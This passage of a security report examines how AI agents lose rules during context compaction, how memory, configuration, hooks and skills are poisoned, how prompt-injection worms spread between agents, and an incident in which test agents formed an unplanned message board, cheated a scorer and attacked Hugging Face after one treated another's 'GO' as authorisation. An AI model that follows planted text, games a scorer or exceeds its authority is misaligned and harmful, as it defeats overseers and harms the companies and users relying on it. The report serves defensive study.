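- The agent had ordered from Supplier B several times, and a summary of the session recorded the habit and omitted the limit. The goal has drifted.

The stored words are the same whether the manager revised the goal, an attacker replaced it or it drifted, so the harness needs to record what caused the change. The change is a revision if a message from the manager asked for it, an attacker's replacement if it came from outside text that the manager had not authorised, and drift if it had neither origin.

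A defence that always restores the original goal would undo the manager's decision along with the attacker's, while one that accepts every recent change would keep both. An agent can also drift from its instructions while their stored text stays the same. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites Gamage (2026), who found that agents follow prohibitions less well as a conversation grows longer and attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text.

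### What a summary leaves out

Compaction is a common cause of drift because it replaces the agent's record of its instructions with a summary. The summary is meant to help the agent continue the task, so it focuses on the objective, the progress and the next step. It can easily omit a rule that the user gave once, hours earlier, and the harness may have no other copy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an email inbox. They asked an agent running GPT-OSS-120B to suggest which emails to delete, but to delete nothing until the user approved. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness summarised it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

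In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). Repeating the rule straight after the summary reduced the sessions with deletions to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long records of chats, tool use and research. The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average, though GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. Many of the records were assembled from unrelated conversations, which may have made the rules easier to lose. But the team also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software issues, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of them.

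*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on coding work that lasted for hours. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth.

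The agents' scores showed little sign of this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent that forgets part of its progress can reread its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The rules against cheating came from only two rebuilding tasks, and an agent that loses a rule doesn't always break it.

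Chen measured how often agents break a rule after their context is summarized. Each test gave an agent a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that broke the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the context. After the context had been summarized once, they broke it in 30% of runs. In a set of runs on five of the models, which included some attacks, agents broke 38% of the rules the summary had dropped and none of those it had kept.

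Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, because the models' training already discourages breaking those. The manager's €500 limit is a company rule, so the agent may follow it only if the summary includes it.

Chen kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure may be too high for a harness with longer ones. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry.

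### When a remark becomes a rule

A summary can also overstate what someone said. Suppose the manager remarks during a long session that Supplier B was quick last time. If the summary lists Supplier B as the preferred supplier, it turns a passing comment into a standing preference. The agent can't check the original wording once the harness has discarded the conversation.

Wang, Salle and Chen and their co-workers counted only lost rules, so their results don't show how often remarks become rules. The closest example is one of the inbox sessions, in which the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. Such rewriting may also help explain why repeating the rule didn't prevent every deletion.

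### Making a summary forget on purpose

An attacker can exploit compaction by placing text in a tool result to get the summariser to leave out a rule. In Chen's main test, GLM-5.1 broke no rules after an ordinary summary, but it broke them in 22% of runs under this attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted the first version of the attack, but broke company rules in 65% of runs when Chen tried several wordings and kept the most effective. The resulting summary lacks the rule but contains no hostile instruction for a filter to find, so the attack looks like drift.

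Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules separately and puts them back into the context after every summary, which adds about 47 tokens each time. It reduced violations to zero in the main tests, with and without an attack. Wang and colleagues built a similar tool that kept over 90% of rules.

Pinning was weaker against a message faked to look like it came from the system's operator, with rules meant to replace the pinned ones. Agents then broke the pinned rules in 17% of runs, or 10% when the pinned text said that messages could not override it. The manager has to be able to raise the €500 limit, so the harness needs to receive such changes through a channel that text in the context can't imitate, such as a settings page behind the manager's login.

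### Why a hostile write can look like an ordinary one

Pinned rules, schedules and memories are often stored in files that the agent can edit. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies how well Linux can protect such files on a user's own machine. The paper uses "self-state" to mean the stored memory, instructions and configuration that shape an agent's later behaviour. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent's decisions, for example through a prompt injection, and examines what protection the operating system can still provide.

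Suppose the research agent adds a supplier's new phone number to its memory file on Monday. On Tuesday, a hostile web page leads it to add a false bank account. Both times, the same program adds a line of similar length to the same file, under the same user account. A defence with only this information has to allow both writes or block both.

Chen and colleagues express this as a condition. Let R be a file, L(R) the set of legitimate operations on it, A(R) the set of hostile ones, and π(x) the information that a given defence receives about operation x. The defence can't separate the two kinds when:

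there are a ∈ A(R) and ℓ ∈ L(R) with π(a) = π(ℓ)

"∈" means "belongs to". The condition depends on what information the defence receives. A defence that also received the file's contents or the agent's current task might be able to tell the writes apart.

### The 23 cases and four workloads

The study sorts attacks by the type of file, the operation and the size of the change. The size can be a whole file, a large edit, roughly a line, or at most four bytes, which is enough to change a digit or switch a setting off. The study leaves out combinations that don't apply, which gives 23 cases.

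| Target | Change existing text | Add text | Delete | Block access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Instructions | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Configuration | 4 | – | – | 1 | 5 |

Blocking an agent's access to an instruction file can be as harmful as deleting the file, because some agents treat a file they can't read as missing and carry on without its rules.

These 23 cases are a catalogue rather than a count of attacks, of which the team ran 55. In 35 of the attacks, planted text led the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the operation directly under the agent's account. Every attack used a single change, so the results don't cover an attacker who makes many small edits over several weeks.

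For comparison, the team recorded normal activity in four workloads: coding, knowledge work, operations (which included the agent configuring itself) and general assistance. They used 176 runs to train the detectors and another 60 to count false alarms. The agent legitimately changed its own state in 32 of those 60 runs.

### Prevention, false alarms and recovery

The prevention test covered six ways of altering a memory file: overwriting it, adding to it, cutting it short, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it.

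| Protection | Operations blocked | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent's account | 3 of 6 | Replace, delete, restore write permission |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | 4 of 6 | Replace, delete |
| Immutable flag, AppArmor or Landlock | 6 of 6 | None |

Marking a file read-only doesn't stop an agent that controls the folder from putting a different file in its place. The protections in the last row, all standard Linux features, blocked every route the team tested. They also blocked an update the operator had approved, because it used the same account and operation.

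The detectors had a similar problem. The table compares several of them. "Natural runs" are the 60 normal ones.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught | False alarms in natural runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a protected file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Operations that match a rule | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
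| Statistical model for each workload | Writes of unusual size or timing | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Learned patterns in writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised a false alarm in every natural run that changed the agent's state, so its alarms showed that the state had changed but not whether the change was hostile. STIDE raised an alarm almost every time the agent did anything. The last two detectors had fewer false alarms but could judge only the 23 attacks that involved a measurable write. CART caught 15 of these, or 27% of all 55 attacks. Its false alarm rate was 5%, an estimate based on only 20 scenarios. At that rate, a company that runs 100 sessions a day would have to investigate about five false alarms daily.

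The system's logs still showed which file had been changed and which program had changed it in all 21 attacks and all 21 matched normal runs. That is useful after an attack, but the evidence looked the same in the attacks and the normal runs.

Recovery worked well when the agent could not reach the backup. A protected backup survived an attack that also tried to destroy it, while a backup under the agent's own account did not. The protected backup also restored the files in all eight further attacks. Someone still has to choose which version to restore. A recent copy may contain the attacker's change, and an older one may lack legitimate work. A typical session changed one self-state file, but the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files per session across the workloads, so restoring a day-old copy would undo far more changes for some agents than for others.

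### Tests on OpenClaw and related agents

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whole agent platforms instead of file protections. Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, includes 60 tasks in which an attacker tries to corrupt the memory or configuration of OpenClaw or one of two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. NemoClaw adds some separation between processes, and SeClaw is a hardened version with a sandbox, memory audits and snapshots.

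The attacks arrive through a document the user asks the agent to process, an installed skill that writes directly to memory, a side effect of ordinary work, or a configuration change. The test checks whether the planted content survives a restart and whether it changes what the agent does in a later, harmless conversation.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
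| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

The percentages show how often the attacks succeeded. Hardening helped both GPT models, but the other three models did worse on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. The difference is one task for Gemini 3 Flash, which could be chance, and 13 tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. Niu and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's result to SeClaw's structured tool calls, which have required fields. The model left passwords out of free text on OpenClaw, but filled in the required fields with the real values on SeClaw.

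Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on OpenClaw and 45% on SeClaw, a difference of roughly six tasks out of 60. SeClaw accepts fewer configuration settings, which made six of the ten configuration attacks impossible. Its audits and snapshots lowered the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. Nearly all of the average improvement therefore came from removing settings that an attacker could change, which also made the product less flexible.

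### A setting that ran before the user agreed

Attacks on memory and instructions usually work only if a model treats hostile text as true or follows its instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates these attacks from malicious content in the harness's own settings and from ordinary malware, because the three leave different evidence and need different remedies. Most of the best-documented cases outside the laboratory involve malicious harness settings or ordinary malware.

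In *Caught in the Hook*, published on 25 February 2026, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point described flaws they had found in Claude Code. One of them, CVE-2025-59536, involved hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Claude Code read hooks from settings stored in a project's folder, so whoever wrote the project could choose commands that would run on other people's computers.

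The attack took three steps:

1. The attacker put a hook in the settings of a code repository.
2. A developer copied the repository and opened it in Claude Code.
3. The harness read the settings and ran the command.

According to Check Point, this could happen before the developer consented to anything. Check Point also investigated other settings, including some that could expose the developer's key for Anthropic's service. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Patched Remote Code Execution and API Theft Flaws in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic has since fixed the flaws.

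The harness ran the command without calling the model, so even a model trained to resist every prompt injection would not have stopped the attack. The fix was a conventional software change.

### The Mini Shai-Hulud package attack

In May 2026, attackers used the same kind of hook to stay on developers' computers. Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads itself), travelled through npm and PyPI, the public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* dates the first wave to 11 May and counts more than 170 infected packages. The worm took over the automated workflows that publish new package versions, then installed software that stole passwords and keys.

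A second wave on 19 May hit 317 packages in 22 minutes, according to the security company Armor. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* traces that wave to one stolen npm account, whose owner maintained a widely used group of packages.

According to Sonar, the worm then added a start-up hook to the project's Claude Code settings on the infected machine. Whenever a developer opened the project, the harness ran the hook, which searched more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations for credentials and sent what it found to the attackers, without showing anything on the screen. The worm also changed the settings of VS Code, a popular code editor, so it didn't depend on an AI agent.

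Armor reports that the worm wrote these settings into every repository it could reach. Removing the infected package therefore left the hooks in place, and a colleague who downloaded one of those repositories could get them too. Armor credits the detailed analysis to StepSecurity, Socket, Mend.io and the Cloud Security Alliance. Armor, Expel and Sonar all sell security products, but their accounts agree on how the hooks worked.

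The attack used only ordinary malicious code. The coding agent was useful to the attackers because developers open it every day and it runs commands from a file that few people read.

### Skills that mix text and code

A skill is a folder of written instructions and, often, scripts for the agent to run. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that a user who approves a skill once may give it lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. In December 2025, researchers used a weaponised skill to run real ransomware.

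A cautious model may refuse to follow a skill's harmful written instructions, but it has no chance to refuse code that runs inside the harness. In Niu and colleagues' tests, malicious plugins bundled with skills succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with all five models, but never on SeClaw, which doesn't load such plugins. Whether a better model would protect a company therefore depends on which part of a skill would do the damage.

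### Making the files read-only

One simple proposal is to let agents read their instructions, schedules and settings but never change them. The case is strong for configuration, because an agent that orders paper has little reason to edit its own start-up hooks, and read-only access would prevent a hostile sentence on a supplier's page from leading it to do so. A rule in a protected file would also survive compaction if the harness reloads the file.

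A read-only rule for a settings file also has to block replacing or deleting the file. Even then, it wouldn't have stopped attacks using CVE-2025-59536, because the hostile settings were already in the repository when the developer downloaded it. Settings that arrive from outside need a different check, such as showing the developer each command before the harness first runs it.

Read-only files are also a bigger handicap when the agent is meant to learn more. An agent with no writable memory would forget the supplier's new phone number and repeat mistakes that the manager had corrected. It couldn't save a better way of comparing prices or schedule a reminder to chase a late delivery. A complete ban on changes would rarely get in the way in the workload where the average session changed 0.15 self-state files, but it would interfere with most of what the agent learned in the workload where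 the average was 2.09.

Chen and colleagues suggest making updates to self-state a separate step, with its own authority. Either the agent would submit each proposed change to a trusted program, which would decide whether to write it, or the harness would allow changes only during a set phase. They didn't build or test either version. To tell the two identical writes apart, the trusted program would also need information that the file system doesn't supply, such as the task the agent was doing and the source of the new text.

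The rules could differ by type of file. In the purchasing system, only the manager would be able to change the €500 limit or the start-up settings, while the research agent could keep adding notes that other agents treat as unverified. The schedule is harder to restrict, because the main agent has good reasons to write to it. The company could let the agent add one-time tasks but require the manager's approval for repeating ones. A hostile page might still get the agent to schedule a single task, but not an order that repeats every Friday until someone notices.

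## Attack paths that combine delegation, memory and changed goals

A single scheduled task is enough to cause a loss if the main agent delegates it to the payments agent. In the purchasing system, a sentence from a supplier's page could pass through the shared memory, the daily schedule and a delegated task before any money moves. The agents also take each of these steps in their normal work.

### From a supplier's page to a payment

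Suppose a supplier adds a sentence to its price page saying that customers will lose their discount unless they pay a €450 renewal fee by Friday. The company's contract with the supplier mentions no such fee. On Wednesday the manager, who has not seen the page, asks the main agent to put any supplier deadlines into the schedule.

| Day | Actor | What happens | State that changes | Authority used |
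|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Supplier | Adds the fee to its page | The web page | Control of its own site |
| Monday | Research agent | Reads the page while comparing prices (arrow 5) and saves a note about the fee (arrow 11) | Shared memory | Permission to browse and write notes |
| Wednesday | Main agent | Finds the note (arrow 14) and schedules the payment for Friday (arrow 17) | Daily schedule | The manager's request, and permission to add tasks |
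| Friday | Harness | Gives the main agent the day's tasks (arrow 16) | The main agent's context | The company's standing instruction to run the schedule |
| Friday | Main agent | Sends the payments agent a task to pay €450 (arrow 7) | The payments agent's context | Permission to assign payment tasks |
| Friday | Payments agent | Looks up the supplier's account (arrow 15) and orders the payment (arrow 9) | The company's bank balance | Standing permission to pay up to €5,000 |

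A claim on a web page becomes a fact in the memory, then a job in the schedule, and finally an order from the main agent. The agents treat the claim as more authoritative at each step, although none of them gains a permission during the week. By the end, the payments agent is a confused deputy, using its own permissions on the supplier's behalf.

The supplier needs all three features. Memory keeps the claim available after the research agent closes the page. The schedule starts a payment that the manager never requested. Delegation gets the claim to the agent that can pay.

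Blocking any of these steps outright would also stop useful work. The research agent should record fees, since real suppliers charge them, and the manager asked for deadlines. To see the danger in Monday's note, someone would have to foresee that a different agent would turn it into a task two days later.

### How the chances multiply

As with memory poisoning, the chance that the whole attack works is the product of the chances of its steps. Take these invented numbers:

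- 0.9 that the research agent writes the fee into memory
- 0.5 that the memory returns the note when the main agent looks for deadlines
- 0.6 that the main agent uses the note by scheduling a payment
- 0.8 that the main agent delegates the payment on Friday and the payments agent makes it.

P(one exposure succeeds) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216

An exposure is one complete opportunity for the attack, from the reading of the page to the Friday payment. The supplier's page might give ten companies with similar software one exposure each. If the exposures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

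P(at least one of ten) = 1 − (1 − 0.216)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

An attack that fails almost four times in five would therefore probably work somewhere.

The four numbers within one exposure can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Rates from separate experiments often don't meet that condition. For example, a study that measures how often a memory system retrieves notes written by researchers may overstate how often it retrieves notes that an agent has shortened.

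The calculation for ten exposures assumes they are independent, and in practice several things would break that assumption. Suppose half of the companies use a memory system that never returns such notes, while attacks on the other half succeed 43.2% of the time. An attack on a randomly chosen company still has a 21.6% chance of success. But if all ten exposures happen at one randomly chosen company, the chance of at least one success is only about 50%, because half of the companies are immune.

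Exposures can also affect each other. A manager who notices the first false payment may prevent the rest. But a summary could be more likely to keep the claim if several pages repeat it, and a supplier that sees one wording fail can try another.

A strong control at one step lowers the chance that the whole attack path succeeds. If the payments agent needed the manager's approval for any payment without an approved order, the 0.8 might fall to 0.05, but not to zero, because the manager might sometimes approve without reading. One exposure would then succeed about 1.4% of the time, and at least one of ten independent exposures would succeed about 13% of the time.

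### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, demonstrated a real chain from an ordinary task to lasting changes in an agent's behaviour. Their target was Claude Code, and they reported the problem to Anthropic, which has since changed the product. One of the team, writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for a software security foundation, calls the attack MemoryTrap. It worked as follows:

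1. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a repository that contained the attacker's files.
2. Claude Code offered to install the software packages the repository needed, and the developer approved.
3. A script ran during the installation. It rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer and changed settings that applied to all of them.
4. In later sessions, the harness put the poisoned memory into the system prompt. The changed settings also added the attacker's text whenever the developer sent a message.

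The script could also turn the memory feature back on if the developer had switched it off. The effect lasted across projects, sessions and reboots.

The team first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code obeyed it on every prompt. They then planted false security advice and asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. Claude Code recommended putting the key directly in a source file that the developer would share with the project, and gave no warning. Cisco's post does not report a success rate over repeated trials.

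From version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. This gives a poisoned note less authority as an instruction, but it doesn't stop an installation script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, so scripts that run under the user's account may change settings and memories. Anthropic also holds users responsible for checking the packages they install.

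Anthropic's position follows normal practice in computer security, since a hostile script running under the user's account could steal files without an agent's help. Mini Shai-Hulud stole passwords and keys this way. But a developer who approves an installation for one project would not expect it to change the agent's advice in every other project.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that one poisoned memory could reach other people and subagents. Cisco demonstrated the spread across sessions, but its post does not show a poisoned memory reaching another user or a subagent. Both are plausible. A main agent could repeat the memory's false advice in a task for a subagent, which would receive it as a user message. A colleague's agent could pick it up from a shared memory, or from insecure code the first agent had added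 to a shared project.

Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until an agent treats them alike. He recommends recording where memories came from, giving them expiry dates, and scanning data when one agent passes it to another.

### Text that copies itself

An attack keeps spreading only if each affected agent passes on something that affects the next. Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi introduced in 2024, was an early demonstration of this with language models. It is named after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

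Matsuoka describes an updated version of the study that targeted an email assistant, which stored incoming messages and looked them up when it wrote new ones. A hostile email contained an instruction to copy the email's text into the reply, along with private details from the user's other messages. The next assistant stored that reply and could then repeat the process.

The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. In one set-up, about one in five messages written by an affected assistant compromised a new assistant. In a chain of 20 assistants, the text kept copying itself and carrying out its task nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced both models. The researchers built the email programs themselves, and in some versions a person had to send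 the draft reply.

AgentWorm, from 2026, added lasting changes to an agent's configuration. Matsuoka reports that its researchers ran 2,250 trials on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in an isolated test network. A single message could lead an agent to write hostile text into its start-up file, act on it after a restart, and send it to other agents. The whole chain worked in 63% of trials. Once written to the start-up file, the text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

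Blocking the harmful command did not always stop the spread, because an agent that failed to carry it out could still store the text and pass it to an agent with more permissions. A sandbox that prevented changes to the start-up file reduced the full chain's success rate to zero. Written warnings to the model were much less effective; even the most specific lowered the success rate only from 65% to 37%.

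In the purchasing system, the research agent might be unable to pay a false fee, but its note could still reach an agent that can. Testing only whether the research agent can cause a payment by itself would therefore miss its part in the attack.

### Two classes that sustain spread only together

Matsuoka uses a small mathematical model to show how a group of agents can keep an attack going even if no type of agent could do so alone. Networked agents (class N) can write messages or shared files. More isolated agents (class S) use tools and read some of what the N agents produce. A carrier is an agent that holds the hostile text and can pass it on.

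Each value below is the average number of new carriers that one carrier creates before someone removes it. Matsuoka invented the values to illustrate the method.

| Existing carrier | New N, no controls | New S, no controls | New N, with controls | New S, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One N agent | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| One S agent | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With only N agents, 100 carriers would create 75 new ones, those would create about 56, and the spread would die out. It would die out faster with only S agents. When the classes mix, 100 N carriers create 75 N and 40 S carriers, or 115 in total. The next two generations grow to about 126 and 138 carriers, because S agents also create new N carriers.

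The long-run growth factor per generation is the spectral radius of the matrix, written ρ. For these matrices it is the larger of the two eigenvalues. If the entries are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, then:

ρ = ½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

Without controls:

ρ = ½ × [1.20 + √(0.09 + 0.88)] ≈ 1.092

With controls:

ρ = ½ × [0.47 + √(0.0529 + 0.032)] ≈ 0.381

The expected number of carriers grows at first if the value is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The controls in the example isolate messages, quarantine imported data, stop agents from changing their own start-up state, and remove carriers faster. With these controls in place, 100 N carriers would lead to about 43 new carriers, then 17, then 6.

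If each class would die out alone, the two together can sustain the spread only when:

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Without controls, bc is 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.1375. Halving only the flow from N to S, from 0.40 to 0.20, would lower bc to 0.11 and ρ to about 0.96. A company might therefore stop the growth by restricting one connection between two groups of agents, without changing anything within either group.

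This calculation describes only the early stage of an outbreak. It assumes a large supply of unaffected agents and stable conditions, and treats carriers as independent within each class. Companies often run many agents on the same model with the same credentials, so one successful text may affect them all at once. A system with three agents, like the purchasing example, is too small for these averages to predict what happens. For a large company, the condition on bc is the useful result because it shows that both classes can pass separate tests while the combination fails.

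### Controls that close every route

Matsuoka asks more broadly how hostile text could cause damage across a large population of agents. In his scenario, many agents carry a hidden rule, and when a later message activates it, they delete everything they can reach, including backups. He calls this "Order 66", after a command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its leaders.

The scenario requires all six of these conditions:

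- **I:** a hostile rule is present in the system.
- **D:** the rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- **T:** something activates the rule.
- **A:** the agent has authority for the harmful action.
- **W:** that authority covers a valuable target.
- **U:** detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

Matsuoka writes C for all six together. The attack also has to reach many agents, and he distinguishes three routes, where "∧" means "and":

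| Route | Conditions | How it reaches many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common release | C ∧ R_I ∧ R_T | A shared model or skill already contains the rule (R_I), and a trigger reaches many of its users (R_T) |
| Later seeding | C ∧ R_S ∧ R_T | Outside text plants the rule in many memories or configurations (R_S), and a trigger reaches them (R_T) |
| Worm | C ∧ R_P | Affected agents pass the rule or trigger to other agents (R_P) |

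A cut set is a group of conditions that closes every route when a defender prevents all of them. It is minimal if leaving out any one of its members would open a route again. Matsuoka finds these minimal cut sets:

- any single condition from I, D, T, A, W and U
- R_T and R_P together
- R_I, R_S and R_P together.

A defender can block every route by preventing any one of the six conditions they share. Otherwise, the defender must block the ways an attack can reach many agents. Blocking triggers (R_T) closes the release and seeding routes, but the defender must also block R_P to stop a worm from spreading between agents. Scanning every new model before use addresses only R_I and does not stop a rule from entering an agent's memory a month later.

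Some of the single-condition cuts are much harder to achieve than others, although they are equally good in theory. To rule out I, D or T, a company would have to recognise every hostile rule or trigger, whatever its wording. Ordinary software can limit authority (A) or keep a valuable target out of reach (W) without understanding the text. The control has to run outside the model and cover every way of performing the action, because a single tool left uncovered would keep the route open.

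In the purchasing system, this favours checking Friday's payment over searching Monday's notes for hostile sentences. If the bank accepted only payments that the manager had approved through a separate login, the supplier's claim could pass through memory, schedule and delegation without causing a payment. Good recovery (preventing U) would help less here than in the deletion scenario, because a company can restore deleted files from a protected backup but may not be able to get a payment back.

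The proof is sound for the three routes in the model, but a real system may have others, and its designers may not know every way one agent can reach another.

### Which parts have happened

To keep laboratory results separate from real attacks, Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers built the attack and measured it in controlled conditions | Morris II, AgentWorm |
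| B | A real product or released file showed the weakness, without proof of malicious use | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak company data through a hostile email |
| C | Someone confirmed a real compromise or malicious product outside the laboratory | Mini Shai-Hulud |
| D | Someone asserted that the step was possible without observing it | A suspected motive or ability |

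The evidence for an attack chain has to be graded separately from the evidence for its steps. If every step has level C evidence from a different incident, we know that each step is possible, but not that anyone has carried out the whole attack. The success rates may also change when an attacker combines the steps.

Two incidents from 2025 resembled parts of the Order 66 scenario. In July, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant. Amazon's cloud division said a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. In August, malware in the Nx software packages tried to make coding agents already on victims' computers search for sensitive files. The malware attempted this without any hidden rule in the agents.

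Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that followed the complete path from a dormant rule to destruction across many agents. He also lists a shorter path, much like the purchasing example, in which a poisoned memory leads to a payment weeks later. He knew of no report of a real loss from this path. Public evidence could miss such losses, because a company that lost money through a false note might not know the cause or might not disclose it.

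### A message board nobody had planned

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unplanned board, and about 700 joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI.

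The investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. They warn that these agents made errors and may have overstated how impressive the collaboration was. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential details. The message count comes from a direct record of the board, so it is more reliable than the detailed explanations of why the investigated agents acted as they did.

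The main message board began on 8 July, when an agent with an apparently impossible task left a request for help in a service that other agents used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many were trying to cheat an automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

Memory, delegation and changing goals all appeared on the board, although nobody had set it up for them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this kind of communication often started when an agent left a note in an outside system as a memory aid and other agents found it. OpenAI's technical report dates the first such request to 12 May, during a training run. In early July, staff rebuilt the shared service after an outage, which erased an earlier board. Agents made another within days, so erasing the stored messages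 did not stop the behaviour.

The agent that started the main board later gave its research notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes passed on through other agents.

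These assignments followed no planned rule of attenuation. Agents also posted login details they had found, which agents in separate evaluations could then use. In ordinary delegation, a harness can limit what the main agent passes on, but here one agent could gain access through another even though neither harness was set up to share it.

Messages also changed some agents' goals. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission and continued, though neither had the right to authorise the attack. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

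The incident is strong evidence that agents can create a communication channel while a system runs, even when its designers intend to keep them apart. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may serve as a channel. In Matsuoka's terms, a company could switch off its agents' messaging tool and believe it had blocked contact between them (R_P), while they left each other notes elsewhere.

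It is much weaker evidence about attacks by outsiders, because no outsider was steering the agents. The reports therefore can't show how easily someone could plant a message on such a board, or how many agents would obey it. It also wasn't an Order 66 attack, because it did not depend on a dormant rule that someone had planted in advance.

The conditions also differed from those in an ordinary company. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the tests used reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could make attempts to compromise infrastructure during these tests more than 100 times rarer. The agents also worked on similar tasks with the same or similar models, which METR suggests may explain why they understood each other's very short messages.

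An outsider's message might have seemed less familiar to the agents. But they chose the names they signed with, so a name on the board was poor evidence of who had written a message. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

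## Does a static architecture diagram miss these paths?

OpenAI's test agents communicated through a board that nobody had designed, whereas the supplier's €450 fee travelled along arrows that were on the purchasing diagram from the start. Both cases look like evidence against diagrams made at design time, but they reveal different faults. The argument against such diagrams has three premises and a conclusion:

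1. A static diagram fixes a system's components and data flows at design time.
2. While they run, agents add delegates, channels, memories and goals.
3. Some harmful paths depend on those additions.
4. A review of the diagram alone therefore misses those paths.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by definition, but a box can stand for things that don't exist yet. The shared memory box covers every note an agent will ever write, so a new note doesn't make the drawing wrong. It only leaves the drawing less detailed than the running system. *BRA-Audit*, a method for inspecting groups of agents while they work, shows the difference. *BRA-Audit* (2026) represents a running system as a graph that changes over time:

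Gₜ = (Vₜ, Eₜ)

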